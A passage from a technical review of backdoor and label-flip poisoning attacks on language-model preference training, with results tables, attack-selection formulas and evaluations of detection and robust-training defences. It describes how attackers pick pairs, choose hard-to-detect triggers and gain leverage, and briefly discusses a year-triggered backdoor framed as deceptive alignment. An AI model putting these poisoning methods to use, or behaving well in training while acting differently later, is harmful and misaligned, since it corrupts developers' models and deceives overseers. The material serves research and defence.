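s = β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

where π is the trained model's probability for a response and π₀ is the probability before DPO. A high s means that the model has learned to prefer the chosen response strongly. The attacker takes the pairs with the highest scores, adds the trigger to their prompts and flips their labels.

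These pairs have a large effect because DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(−s), which is small when the model already agrees with the label. Once the model has learned the ordinary preferences, a pair with s = 3 has a weight of only 0.05. Flipping its label raises the weight to 0.95, about twenty times the original.

The table gives GPT-4's average rating of how harmful Llama 2's answers were when the trigger was present, from 1 to 5.

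| Poisoned pairs | After 2 passes through the data | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 5%, random | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 5%, selected | 3.98 | 4.32 |

The 0.5% result depends on long training. After two passes, selection made little difference at that rate. Even after five passes, a clean reward model rated the attack with 0.5% selected pairs as weaker than the one with 4% random pairs. For Mistral, another model of about the same size, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs had a modest effect and poisoning 1% had a much larger one.

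An attacker who selects pairs also needs more access, to the whole dataset and preferably to a copy of the victim's model. The highest-scoring pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested. An annotator who sees only a few hundred pairs couldn't select pairs this way.

### Four detectors tested on the poisoned pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested four ways of finding the poison, all on models trained with 5% poison, about 2,100 pairs.

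- **Spectral scores.** They computed these from each of Mistral's last two layers, one layer at a time. The scores did not separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, so removing the top 10% left most of the poison in place.
- **Gradient clusters.** They grouped the pairs by their last-layer gradients in Llama 2. The only clusters that were mostly poison contained between one and five pairs.
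- **High loss.** Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the attacker had chosen the pairs at random, by score or by gradient.
- **Low loss.** Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison chosen by score, but did poorly on the other two kinds.

The low-loss filter is the only one that helped. It would remove about 4,250 pairs, of which roughly 1,280 (30%) would be poisoned. About 850 poisoned pairs would remain, or 2.2% of the data. That may still be enough for the attack to work, because poisoning 1% worked on the same model, though the remaining pairs could be less effective than the ones removed.

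The gradient test may be less conclusive than it looks. It adapts a method from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that works early in training, but Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a model already trained on the poisoned data.

Several differences from image classification could explain the failures, although the paper doesn't test them. The spectral method searches one class at a time, but preference pairs have no classes, so it has to search harmless conversations about cooking, divorce and car repairs together. The poison therefore has to stand out against much greater variation in the clean data.

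A poisoned image classifier learns to move a stop sign with a sticker on it across the boundary between two classes, and the result is visible in its last layer. DPO instead changes the relative probability of two whole responses. That change can be spread over hundreds of tokens, so a representation taken at one point in the text may carry little trace of it.

High loss is also common among clean pairs. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model ranked 27% of test pairs differently from the human label. If the rate were similar in training, about 11,000 clean pairs would look mislabelled, compared with 2,100 actual mislabelled pairs.

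None of the four tests checks the words in the prompts. If hundreds of prompts end in the same rare word, counting words should reveal it, as it did for the fixed trigger word that Draganov and colleagues tested. An attacker therefore has good reason to prefer a trigger that people use often.

### Everyday phrases and triggers the model never saw

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models, using a short, everyday question at the end of the prompt as the trigger. The models were trained with DPO, in a setup that Wu and colleagues later adapted for BenchDoor. One attack edited 3% of the preferred responses to mention a company or a political topic. The other flipped the preference in 5% of the pairs to make the model worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. It used pairs whose responses were about equally good overall, to make the flips harder to notice.

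Vulnerability varied widely between models. On average, the trigger increased mentions of the chosen name by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The second attack lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points and honesty scores by no more than 12. In most cases, the models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

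The attack worked less often when the trigger was an everyday question than when it was a rare word. Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla about 6% of the time with the everyday question and 97% of the time with the rare word. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the rates were 65% and 99%.

The first attack would also leave an obvious trace in the data. In the original 160,800 training pairs, the word "Tesla" appears 56 times in the preferred responses and 53 times in the rejected ones. Poisoning 3% of the pairs adds about 4,800 mentions to the preferred responses only. A developer who compared word counts between the two sets would see the difference. The flipped pairs in the second attack contain no such word, so the developer could only look for the trigger.

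Fu and colleagues describe the effect of the poison rate as log-linear. If f is how often the model mentions the name when the trigger is present, and r is the poison rate,

log f = a·r + b

For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, a is 143 and b is −7.41. With no poison, f is about 0.06%, and each extra percentage point of poison multiplies it by 4.2. A poison rate of 0.1% would therefore raise f only to 0.07%, and doubling f would take a rate of about 0.5%. This is closer to the opposite of Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The formula also breaks down at higher rates, predicting a frequency of 189% for the name "Trump" in the same model at 3% poison.

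Another experiment tested whether a backdoor would spread to triggers that were not in the training data. Each prompt stated the current year. Poisoned prompts gave it as 2024 or 2025, and clean ones as 2022 or 2023. The table shows how helpful the trained models were when prompts gave other years.

| Model | 2020–2021 (unseen) | 2022–2023 (clean) | 2024–2025 (poisoned) | 2026 (unseen) | 2027 (unseen) |
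|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63 | 63 | 27 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 63 | 63 | 18 | 19 | 19 |

The models had learned something like "from 2024 onwards" instead of two separate triggers. Version numbers gave a similar result. Blocking the exact strings found in the data would therefore leave the backdoor working for later years. Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while waiting to behave differently later. That description seems too strong, because the poisoned pairs directly taught the models to answer badly after a certain date.

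### Anger as a trigger

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses violent requests made in an angry tone as the trigger. The backdoor is meant to work on any such request, whatever words the user chooses.

They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry remarks about subjects such as sport, work and politics. They converted each remark into a vector, reduced it to ten dimensions and grouped similar remarks. They then took the most central remark from each group, expecting typical remarks to teach the model more about anger in general than unusual ones. They added these remarks to violent prompts and flipped the labels. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to violent requests containing angry remarks it had not seen.

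| Trigger used in training | 1% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Angry remarks chosen at random | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Central angry remarks | 71.7% | 85.6% |

The first row is surprisingly high, since that model had no reason to connect anger with its trigger. This suggests that these models often obeyed violent requests anyway. On 200 inputs that should not have activated the backdoor, the model with 1% poison and central remarks gave harmful answers about 47 times. Only 50 of those inputs were violent requests, so the model either obeyed most of them even without anger or gave harmful answers to a fair number of harmless requests. A routine safety test should have caught either problem. The comparison includes no unpoisoned model, so it's unclear how much of the harmful behavior came from the attack.

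Dutta and colleagues tried six defences on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 10% poison.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success, unseen remarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.8% |
| ONION | Deletes words that make a text less predictable | 70.5% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes outlying representations | 72.5% |
| Activation clustering | Splits representations into two groups | 75.2% |
| BEEAR | Trains the model to resist internal shifts that cause harmful answers | 72.7% |
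| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 72.3% |
| WAG | Averages the model's weights with another model's | 53.2% |

ONION had little signal to detect, because the angry remarks raised the text's perplexity by only 2.7%, compared with 59% for the rare word. Counting repeated phrases would not help much either, since each remark appeared only two to four times. The two representation detectors did no better than in Pathmanathan's tests, even with twice as much poison.

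Dutta and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to look for poisoned examples. It found more of them, with fewer false alarms, when they told it that the triggers were emotional, and it did better still when they told it what signs to look for in the wording. They consider this impractical because a real defender wouldn't have that information.

At a 10% poison rate, a defender may be able to detect the attack without noticing the anger. The dataset contains about 8,600 violent prompts, and the attack would alter roughly half of them, so anyone who checked a sample would repeatedly find the harmful response marked as better. At 1%, the attack would alter about one violent prompt in twenty, which would be much easier to mistake for careless labelling.

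### Recovering the trigger from a trained model

Fu and colleagues could almost completely remove their backdoors after training, using either of two methods. One trained the model to give normal answers to prompts containing the trigger, and the other trained it to avoid the poisoned responses. The first method requires the trigger and the second requires the poisoned pairs, so a defender has to find one of them first.

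*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to recover triggers hidden in language models. Entrants received five versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, each carrying a different trigger from Rando and Tramèr's attack. They also received a set of training prompts and responses, and a clean reward model to measure how harmful an answer was. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any prompt. The organisers later hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

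Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens, which gives more than 10²² possible five-token strings, too many to try. The two best entries narrowed the search by comparing the five models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at a model's input. All five models had started from the same weights. A token in one model's trigger had appeared unusually often during that model's training, so its embedding should have moved further in that model than in the other four.

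The winning team kept only the tokens that stood out in every comparison, which left 33 to 62 candidates for four models and 480 for the fifth. The team then started from a random string, changed one token at a time and kept any change that made the answers more harmful. For two models it also used gradients to find tokens that made the usual refusal less likely. The runner-up used the embeddings to find fragments of a trigger and guessed the missing pieces of English words.

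The third-placed team repeatedly mixed and altered its best strings, rather than comparing embeddings, to make the opening words of harmful answers more likely. It used sample answers from an earlier poisoned model.

The table shows the sum of the reward model's average scores for the five models, where lower means more harmful. The last column shows how much of the planted triggers' effect each entry reproduced.

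| Strings added to the prompts | Total score | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third place | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place | −33.4 | 91% |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. For one model, the winner found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and drew more harmful output. Such a string can show that a model is unsafe, but it isn't good evidence of poisoning, because researchers have also found strings that defeat the safety training of unpoisoned models.

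Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several sister models with different triggers. A developer who trained the model could compare its embeddings with those in a copy saved before preference training. But ordinary training also changes embeddings, and this comparison would not cancel out those changes as the comparison between sister models did. Fu and colleagues trained their models with LoRA corrections that left the embeddings untouched, so comparing embeddings would show no difference between a poisoned model and the model it started from.

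A defender without a comparison model might use something like the third-placed method. It worked fairly well on four models, but its string for the fifth had little effect. It also depended on knowing that the backdoor produced harmful answers. A defender looking for an unknown bias wouldn't know which answers to make more likely.

The contest was also easier than a real search because entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, and because the poison rate was 25%, five times what the attack needs. Rando and colleagues did not test whether the methods would still work at 5%. Trigger recovery has continued to develop, as in Microsoft's 2026 scanner, but searching for one short string still doesn't suit a backdoor like the one in *GREAT*, which responds to thousands of different remarks.

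When the trigger is fixed, though, recovering even part of it can be enough to find the poisoned data. An ordinary text search for either of the runner-up's two near-complete strings would have found the poisoned prompts.

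## Flipped preference labels without a trigger

An attacker who wants a reward model to score one answer, product or opinion higher everywhere doesn't need a trigger, which would give a defender something to search for. The attacker can change only the preference labels and leave every prompt and response alone. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, by Wu and colleagues, is the first systematic study of this attack. It considers an attacker who has a target outcome and can flip a limited number of labels. The attacker tries either to promote the target, so that the reward model scores it above other outcomes, or to demote it, so that the model scores it below them. For example, a company might promote its own product, or someone might demote accurate answers about vaccines.

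A reviewer can't reliably tell these flips from honest but unusual opinions. Pairs in which one answer gets a fact wrong are easier to check than pairs of polite refusals, where no reference source shows which answer is better.

Wu and colleagues argue that developers might accept even a fall of more than 10% in a reward model's test accuracy, because they could attribute it to disagreement among annotators. That seems to overstate what developers would accept, since a developer who had trained reward models on similar data would probably investigate a fall that large. Most of the attacks reduce accuracy by much less anyway.

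### Choosing which labels to flip

The study uses two families of attack. The first treats each label as a number that can vary between 0 and 1, and calculates how a small change in each label would alter the trained model's score for the target, relative to the average outcome. This requires inverting the Hessian, as influence functions do. The attacker doesn't know the victim's random seed, so they average the effects over several randomly initialised networks, then flip the labels with the largest effects. This method is too slow for large models. On Atari games, one version took about 12 hours per attack.

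The second family is much simpler. To promote a target, the attacker finds the pairs whose losing outcome most resembles it and flips their labels. To demote a target, the attacker does the same to the pairs whose winning outcome most resembles it. The attacker can measure resemblance using the raw inputs, a network's representations or the scores of a reward model trained on clean data. A dishonest annotator could do a rough version of this by eye.

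### How few flips were enough

The experiments used answers compared for safety, Amazon product reviews, and recordings of simulated robots and Atari games. Wu and colleagues made the task hard by promoting the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest. The table shows how often this target outscored other outcomes under the best promotion attack.

| Data | Pairs flipped | Attack success rate |
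|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers (LLaMA-7B) | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Hopper robot | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopper robot | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher and Walker robots | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | Up to nearly 50% |

The safety dataset has about 30,000 pairs, so roughly 90 flips made the worst-scoring answer score highest. The result comes from a single training run, and the dataset made the attack easier because it covers a fairly small set of prompts and responses. Many answers are identical or nearly so, which makes flipping the pairs that contain copies of the target very effective. The robot and game results suggest that flipping 0.3% of pairs would not be enough on more varied data.

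Those copies could also help a defender. If the attacker flips only some of the pairs that contain them, nearly identical answers will win in some comparisons and lose in similar ones. A program could list these contradictions. An attacker could avoid this by flipping all of those pairs.

The poisoned reward model also changed the language model trained against it. The language model gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed 5% poisoned data to survive training against the reward model, but it had to work on any harmful request, while this attack only has to produce one particular answer.

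Test accuracy barely changed in the safety experiment. In the other experiments, it fell only slightly when the attacker flipped 1% to 5% of the labels, although none of the methods was designed to preserve it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues described a related attack, RankPoison, in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Large Language Models* (2023). It selects labels to flip so that the language model writes longer answers, which take more compute to generate, without lowering its safety scores. A developer who tested only for safety would therefore miss the change. Measuring average answer length would reveal it, but the developer could easily attribute it to honest annotators, who often prefer longer answers too.

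### Defences designed for other attacks

Wu and colleagues then tried defences that other researchers had designed for classification and regression. The spectral test joins the features of each winner and loser into one list, then looks for outlying pairs. The loss filter trains a reward model, removes the pairs with the highest loss (1.5 times as many as the attacker flipped) and trains again. ALIBI randomises the labels so that no single label has much effect, then uses Bayes' rule to correct for the added noise.

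| Data | Spectral test | Loss filter | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped on Hopper and Walker, not on Reacher |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Limited, usually similar to ALIBI | Limited, but the most consistent |
| Product reviews | Not very effective | Not very effective | With 10% flipped, cut promotion from 100% to about 60% and demotion to about 40% |

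They also tested Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the data, but left it out of the safety experiment because it would have required training the language model repeatedly. Overall, they found that no defence worked consistently.

The failures on the safety data are not surprising. When 0.3% of the data is poisoned, the threshold derived earlier for the spectral method is 1/√(0.003 × 0.997), so the poisoned pairs must differ from the clean ones by about 18 standard deviations. A flip only swaps the two halves of an ordinary pair, which is unlikely to move it that far. Honest disagreement again limits the loss filter. At the rate found for Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model, about 8,000 honest pairs would look mislabelled alongside the 90 flipped ones, and the filter removes only 135 pairs.

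### Annotators and users who vote

Since the labels are so hard to check, a developer may do better to limit how many each annotator supplies. The safety pairs come from a collection of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled by only 70 annotators. Wu and colleagues point out that four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of the collection. They recommend using many annotators, giving each a small share, and having several people label every pair, with the majority label kept.

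Majority voting protects labels well on clear pairs but poorly on close ones. Suppose four of the 70 annotators are dishonest, and three of the 70, chosen at random, label each pair. The dishonest annotators have a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. But another 16% of pairs have exactly one dishonest annotator, whose vote decides the outcome whenever the two honest ones disagree, which is more likely when the pair is close.

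These attackers would also be limited to the pairs assigned to them. Of the 90 pairs in the whole dataset that best promote a particular answer, four annotators with 5.7% of the labels would expect to receive about five. In the robot and Atari experiments, success declined fairly slowly when the attacker could see and change only part of the data. It might decline differently with the safety data, because that attack relies on finding copies of one answer.

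Chatbot companies may also train on votes from ordinary users, who can influence the responses as well as the labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which a user asks a model to give, at random, either a harmless answer or one containing the attacker's claim. The user then upvotes the response if it contains the claim, or downvotes it if it is the harmless answer. After preference training on such votes, the model became more likely to repeat the claim to people who had never asked for it. The attack could teach the model false facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news.

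The user casts the vote in this attack and nobody flips it afterwards, so comparing the user's prompt with the text they voted for is a better check than looking for mislabelled pairs. A developer can use this comparison to see whether the prompt supplied that text. Limiting how many votes each account contributes would also help, although an attacker can open more accounts.

### Why a flip has a fixed effect

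Wu and colleagues' methods use search and approximation to choose which labels to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that an attacker can calculate the effect of a flip exactly when DPO is used with a log-linear model. In this model, each response has a fixed list of features, training adjusts only a list of weights θ, and a response's probability is proportional to e^(θ · features).

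Let d be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is −log σ(z), where z = β(θ · d − b). The constant b comes from the frozen earlier model, and β is DPO's scaling constant.

1. With the original label, the gradient of the loss is −β(1 − σ(z))d.
2. Flipping the label reverses the signs of d and z. Since 1 − σ(−z) = σ(z), the gradient becomes βσ(z)d.
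3. The change is βσ(z)d + β(1 − σ(z))d = βd.

The expression no longer contains the parameters θ, so a flip changes the gradient by the same amount at every point in training. This is also why the two weights in the earlier DPO example, 0.05 before the flip and 0.95 after it, add up to 1.

For example, suppose responses have two features, accuracy and politeness, and the dataset has five pairs. Let β be 1, and let θ start at (0, 0), where the model has no preference for either feature.

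| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in politeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 |

For pair A, the gradient at the start is (−0.45, −0.05). Flipping the label changes it to (0.45, 0.05), a difference of (0.9, 0.1). If θ were (2, 0), the flip would change the gradient from about (−0.13, −0.01) to (0.77, 0.09), which is again a difference of (0.9, 0.1).

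If the attacker wants preference training to have no effect, θ must stay at (0, 0). At that point σ(z) is 0.5 for every pair, and the clean gradient is minus half the total, (−1.0, −0.5). The attacker therefore needs to flip pairs whose differences add up to (1.0, 0.5). No single pair is enough, but the differences for A and B add up to this amount. Flipping those two labels makes the gradient zero, so training leaves θ unchanged.

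The same reasoning works for any other weights the attacker wants the model to end with. The attacker calculates the clean gradient g at those weights and looks for the smallest set of pairs whose vectors βd add up to −g. The attack is therefore a problem of choosing a subset of fixed vectors. Finding the smallest subset is NP-hard in general, and there may be none that sums to exactly −g, but the attacker can settle for a sum that is close.

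Yang and colleagues give a slow lattice-based method for small datasets and a fast greedy one. The greedy method repeatedly picks the pair whose vector lines up best with what remains of −g, then subtracts that vector from the remainder. In a test with 50 real preference pairs, both methods recovered the seven flips that the researchers had used to construct the target. Constructing the target this way guaranteed that a small solution existed, which a real attacker can't count on.

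The result holds only partly for neural networks. Flipping a label still changes the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount depends on the current parameters, so it changes during training. The amount stays fixed in a reward model where only the final linear layer is trained. What the language model learns from that reward model depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### How many flips or added pairs an attack needs

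Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of flips from the same fact. They assume that no response's feature list is longer than 1, measured as a vector, so no d is longer than 2. Each flip can then cancel at most 2β of the gradient, which means

number of flips ≥ (length of g) / 2β

In the five-pair example, g has length 1.12, so the bound gives a minimum of one flip, but the attacker actually needs two. The bound is more informative for large datasets. Because g is a sum over all the pairs, doubling the data doubles both g and the minimum number of flips if the new honest pairs resemble the old ones. If β is 1 and the average gradient over 160,000 pairs has length 0.02 at the attacker's target, the attacker needs at least 1,600 flips, or 1% of the data.

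Unlike the gibberish backdoor in pretraining, this attack requires more flipped labels when a developer collects more honest data. But the share of labels that must be flipped can still be small, such as the 0.3% in the safety experiment.

They also prove conditions under which no attack with K flips can reach a given target. Roughly, an attack is impossible if the pairs' vectors are short and point in many different directions, because the sum of a few such vectors is small. To use these conditions, a defender has to guess the target and know the clean gradient there, which they can only estimate if their data may already be poisoned.

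An attacker can often get the same effect with fewer flips. In the example, flipping C, D and E gives (1.0, 0.5), but so does flipping only A and B. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from any existing attack on a reward model with fixed features and use linear programming to find the smallest set of label changes that produces the same reward model.

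Their bounds treat each label as a probability that the attacker can change by any amount, which is most realistic when many people label each pair. Write the original attack as a list ζ with one entry per pair, giving the change in its label probability. Only part of ζ affects the reward model. Let p be that part, which is the projection of ζ onto the combinations of labels that the features can register. The minimum cost, counted in flips, is then at least

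(sum of the squared entries of p) / (largest entry of p, ignoring signs)

If p keeps every label probability between 0 and 1, the attacker can use p itself, so the minimum is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For the attack on C, D and E, the lower bound is 1.64 and the upper bound is 2.08. The lower bound means that an attacker who can flip only whole labels needs at least two flips, and flipping A and B is enough.

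An attacker can reduce the number of flips most when there are far more pairs than features, because many different sets of flips then have the same effect. This is usually the case for a reward model with a fixed representation. Kusaka and colleagues conclude that a developer who lets untrusted people label k pairs should prepare for a wider range of damage than k ordinary flips would suggest. A better attacker might therefore achieve the same effect as a published attack with fewer flips. However, this attacker has to see the whole labelled dataset, which an annotator normally can't.

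Other attackers can only add pairs. According to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues proved in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) that the number of pairs such an attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset. An added pair can also have less effect than a flip. Adding a copy of an existing pair with the opposite label contributes βσ(z)d to the gradient, compared with βd for flipping the original, because the honest pair remains and pulls the other way. If the model doesn't yet favor either response, the copy has half the effect of a flip. An attacker who writes new responses can choose more useful features, but must still add more pairs as the honest dataset grows. A developer can therefore block the easier attack by protecting existing labels from tampering, and can make the other harder by limiting how much new data any one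 source can add.

### Training that limits the damage

The length of βd doesn't depend on which response won, so a defender can calculate it from poisoned data and know how much harm each flip could do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The defender sets K, an upper limit on the number of flips, and deletes the K pairs with the longest βd. A softer version keeps those pairs but reduces their weight, most of all for the pairs with the longest βd. Neither version tries to identify which pairs were flipped. Both can also include a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point.

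The guarantee limits how far the average gradient can be from the one that ordinary DPO would have on clean data. Let N be the number of pairs, T the sum of the K greatest lengths and δ the next greatest. For any attack with at most K flips, the difference is at most

(Kδ + T)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term covers the harm from deleting honest pairs, and the second covers flips among the pairs that remain. Yang and colleagues also use this limit to derive a limit on how far the final weights can move, provided training stays within a bounded region.

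The formula does not show that trimming helps. Without a defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most T/N, which is never more than the guarantee for trimming. Trimming has a better guarantee only if deleting the K pairs leaves the clean gradient almost unchanged, and a defender would need the clean labels to know that. Whether the method helps must therefore be determined mostly by experiment.

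The main experiment used 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers, with 48,000 labels (30%) flipped as a stress test. The table shows how far each model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels, where zero means no difference.

| Attack | Ordinary DPO | Trimming | Soft trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips on the pairs with the longest βd | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
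| Flips on random pairs | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| No flips, but K set to 48,000 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The first row is the best possible case for trimming, because the defence deletes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, as the last row confirms. Trimming hardly helped against random flips. An older method that corrects for random noise did much better against them, with a divergence of 0.010, but it assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and the researchers gave it the true flip rate.

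The more informative test used the greedy attack, which chooses flips for their direction as well as their length. Its target was a model whose weights had moved from the starting point in the opposite direction to the clean model's. Trimming alone left the final weights slightly further from the clean ones than no defence did (32.3 compared with 30.7). Adding the penalty cut the distance to 21.2. Most of that improvement probably comes from the penalty, since ordinary DPO with the same penalty had a divergence of 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it only to 0.118. But under random flips, the penalised versions diverged by about 0.09, more than twice as much as ordinary DPO.

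Across three datasets, trimming with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack. Most attacks on preference data described so far needed 5% or less, so a developer worried about those has little reason yet to train this way. Yang and colleagues have run only preliminary experiments on small nonlinear models. In a full language model, the effect of each flip changes during training, so a ranking made before training could become outdated.

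## Finding suspect preference labels with influence and anomaly scores

Trimming limits the harm that flipped labels can do, but it doesn't identify them. Other methods rank preference pairs by how suspect they look, so that people can check the top-ranked pairs or a program can delete them.

A preference label can be wrong because of noise (a tired annotator clicked the wrong button), bias (the annotator always favours longer answers) or an attack (someone wants to change the model). These causes can't be told apart from a single pair, but they differ across many pairs. Simple noise has no particular direction, bias follows a habit that many honest people share, and an attacker chooses pairs for their effect on one target.

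However, ordinary inconsistency among annotators can skew labels in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. So labels that lean one way are weak evidence of an attack, and deleting them can change the values a model learns.

### Scoring a pair by its effect on trusted pairs

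Min and colleagues trained reward models on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one test, they picked a fifth of the pairs and marked the longer answer as preferred in each, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. In another, they flipped 4.17% of labels towards the more flattering answer, using flattery ratings from two language models. They then tried to find the flipped labels using a small set of trusted pairs for each test. The length test used 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also shorter, and the flattery test used 171 in which the better answer was less flattering.

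The score is the influence function derived earlier for images, with the loss on the trusted pairs in place of the loss on one test image. A high score means that giving the training pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs. The difficulty is H⁻¹, because even with LoRA the model has 42 million trainable parameters. Min and colleagues use an approximation called DataInf, which turns the score into

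score = −(1/nλ) Σ [g·u − (g·v)(v·u)/(λ + v·v)]

Here u is the gradient of the pair being scored, g is the gradient on the trusted set, λ is a positive constant, and the sum runs over the gradients v of all n training pairs. The formula contains only dot products between gradients, so the program doesn't have to build H.

Storing the gradients is still a problem. Each one takes 160 megabytes, so 100,000 pairs would need 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compress them as follows:

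1. Shuffle the 42 million numbers, using the same order for every gradient.
2. Multiply each number by +1 or −1, chosen at random once and then reused for every gradient.
3. Divide the result into 65,536 equal bins and add up the roughly 640 numbers in each.

This keeps the dot products nearly unchanged. Suppose a bin held only two numbers, a₁ and a₂ from one gradient and b₁ and b₂ from another, with random signs s₁ and s₂. The product of the two sums is

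(s₁a₁ + s₂a₂)(s₁b₁ + s₂b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + s₁s₂(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

The full dot product would also contain the first two terms. The last term is an error that is as likely to be positive as negative, so the errors from thousands of bins largely cancel.

The compressed gradients for 100,000 pairs take up 24.4 gigabytes. Computing and compressing them took 11.1 hours, and scoring then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. The two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.93. The training gradients can be reused, so trying a different trusted set takes little extra time.

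### How many pairs a reviewer must read

Min and colleagues compared influence with four other scores. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pair's activations lie from the average of the trusted pairs, allowing for how much the trusted pairs vary in each direction. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest trusted pair, with k set to 5 or 10. The confidence score flags pairs where the reward model gives the labelled winner a low probability. The entropy score flags pairs where the model gives the two answers nearly equal probabilities.

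The area under the curve (AUC) is the ranking score used in the audits of image labels, and random guessing gets 0.5. Influence reached an AUC of 0.800 for length and 0.711 for flattery, while the other scores were all near or below 0.6.

These figures are easier to judge as an amount of reading. Min and colleagues report the true negative rate, the share of unflipped pairs that a detector leaves alone, when its threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the flips. The number of pairs to read is then

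0.8 × flipped pairs + (1 − true negative rate) × unflipped pairs

The length test has 984 flipped pairs and 14,016 others. At a true negative rate of 0.664, the reviewer reads 787 flipped pairs and about 4,710 others, roughly 5,500 in total. The table gives the result for every score.

| Score | AUC, length | Pairs to read | AUC, flattery | Pairs to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 5,500 | 0.711 | 7,850 |
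| Confidence | 0.616 | 9,750 | 0.585 | 10,600 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 10,150 | 0.533 | 10,900 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 10,550 | 0.533 | 11,550 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 10,900 | 0.560 | 11,450 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 12,000 | 0.5 | 12,000 |

Using influence scores more than halves the number of pairs a reviewer has to read in the length test, but only one in seven of the pairs read is a planted flip, and only one in sixteen in the flattery test. At a minute per pair, the reviewer would spend about 92 hours on the length test and 131 on the flattery test. About 200 flips would remain in the length test, or 1.3% of the data, which is more than the 0.3% that Wu and colleagues' strongest attack needed.

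Flipped labels may be harder to find for flattery partly because the researchers flipped only pairs whose answers differed by less than 1.5 points on a five-point flattery scale. In many of these pairs, the two answers were similarly flattering.

Min and colleagues also showed each pair to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked which answer was more helpful. Each judge outputs a choice instead of a score, so they compared it with influence at the judge's own false positive rate. For length, influence caught 5.3 percentage points more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o and 25.6 more than Gemini. For flattery, the margins were 14.8 and 11.9 points. Giving Gemini up to 50 worked examples instead of three did not help. Both judges date from 2024, and a current model might do considerably better.

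### Mistakes that were already in the data

The "unflipped" pairs in these tests kept their original labels, some of which were also wrong. Min and colleagues ranked the unaltered length data and had four people, including two co-authors, compare the answers without seeing the labels. The four disagreed with the label on 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. For the flattery set, the figures were 55 and 33.

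This is good evidence that the method finds real labelling errors, but it also makes the method less useful for showing that an attack took place. If 13% of the original labels are wrong, 15,000 pairs contain about 1,950 honest mistakes, twice as many as the planted length flips. A reviewer can correct a wrong label near the top of the list but can't tell whether an attacker caused it.

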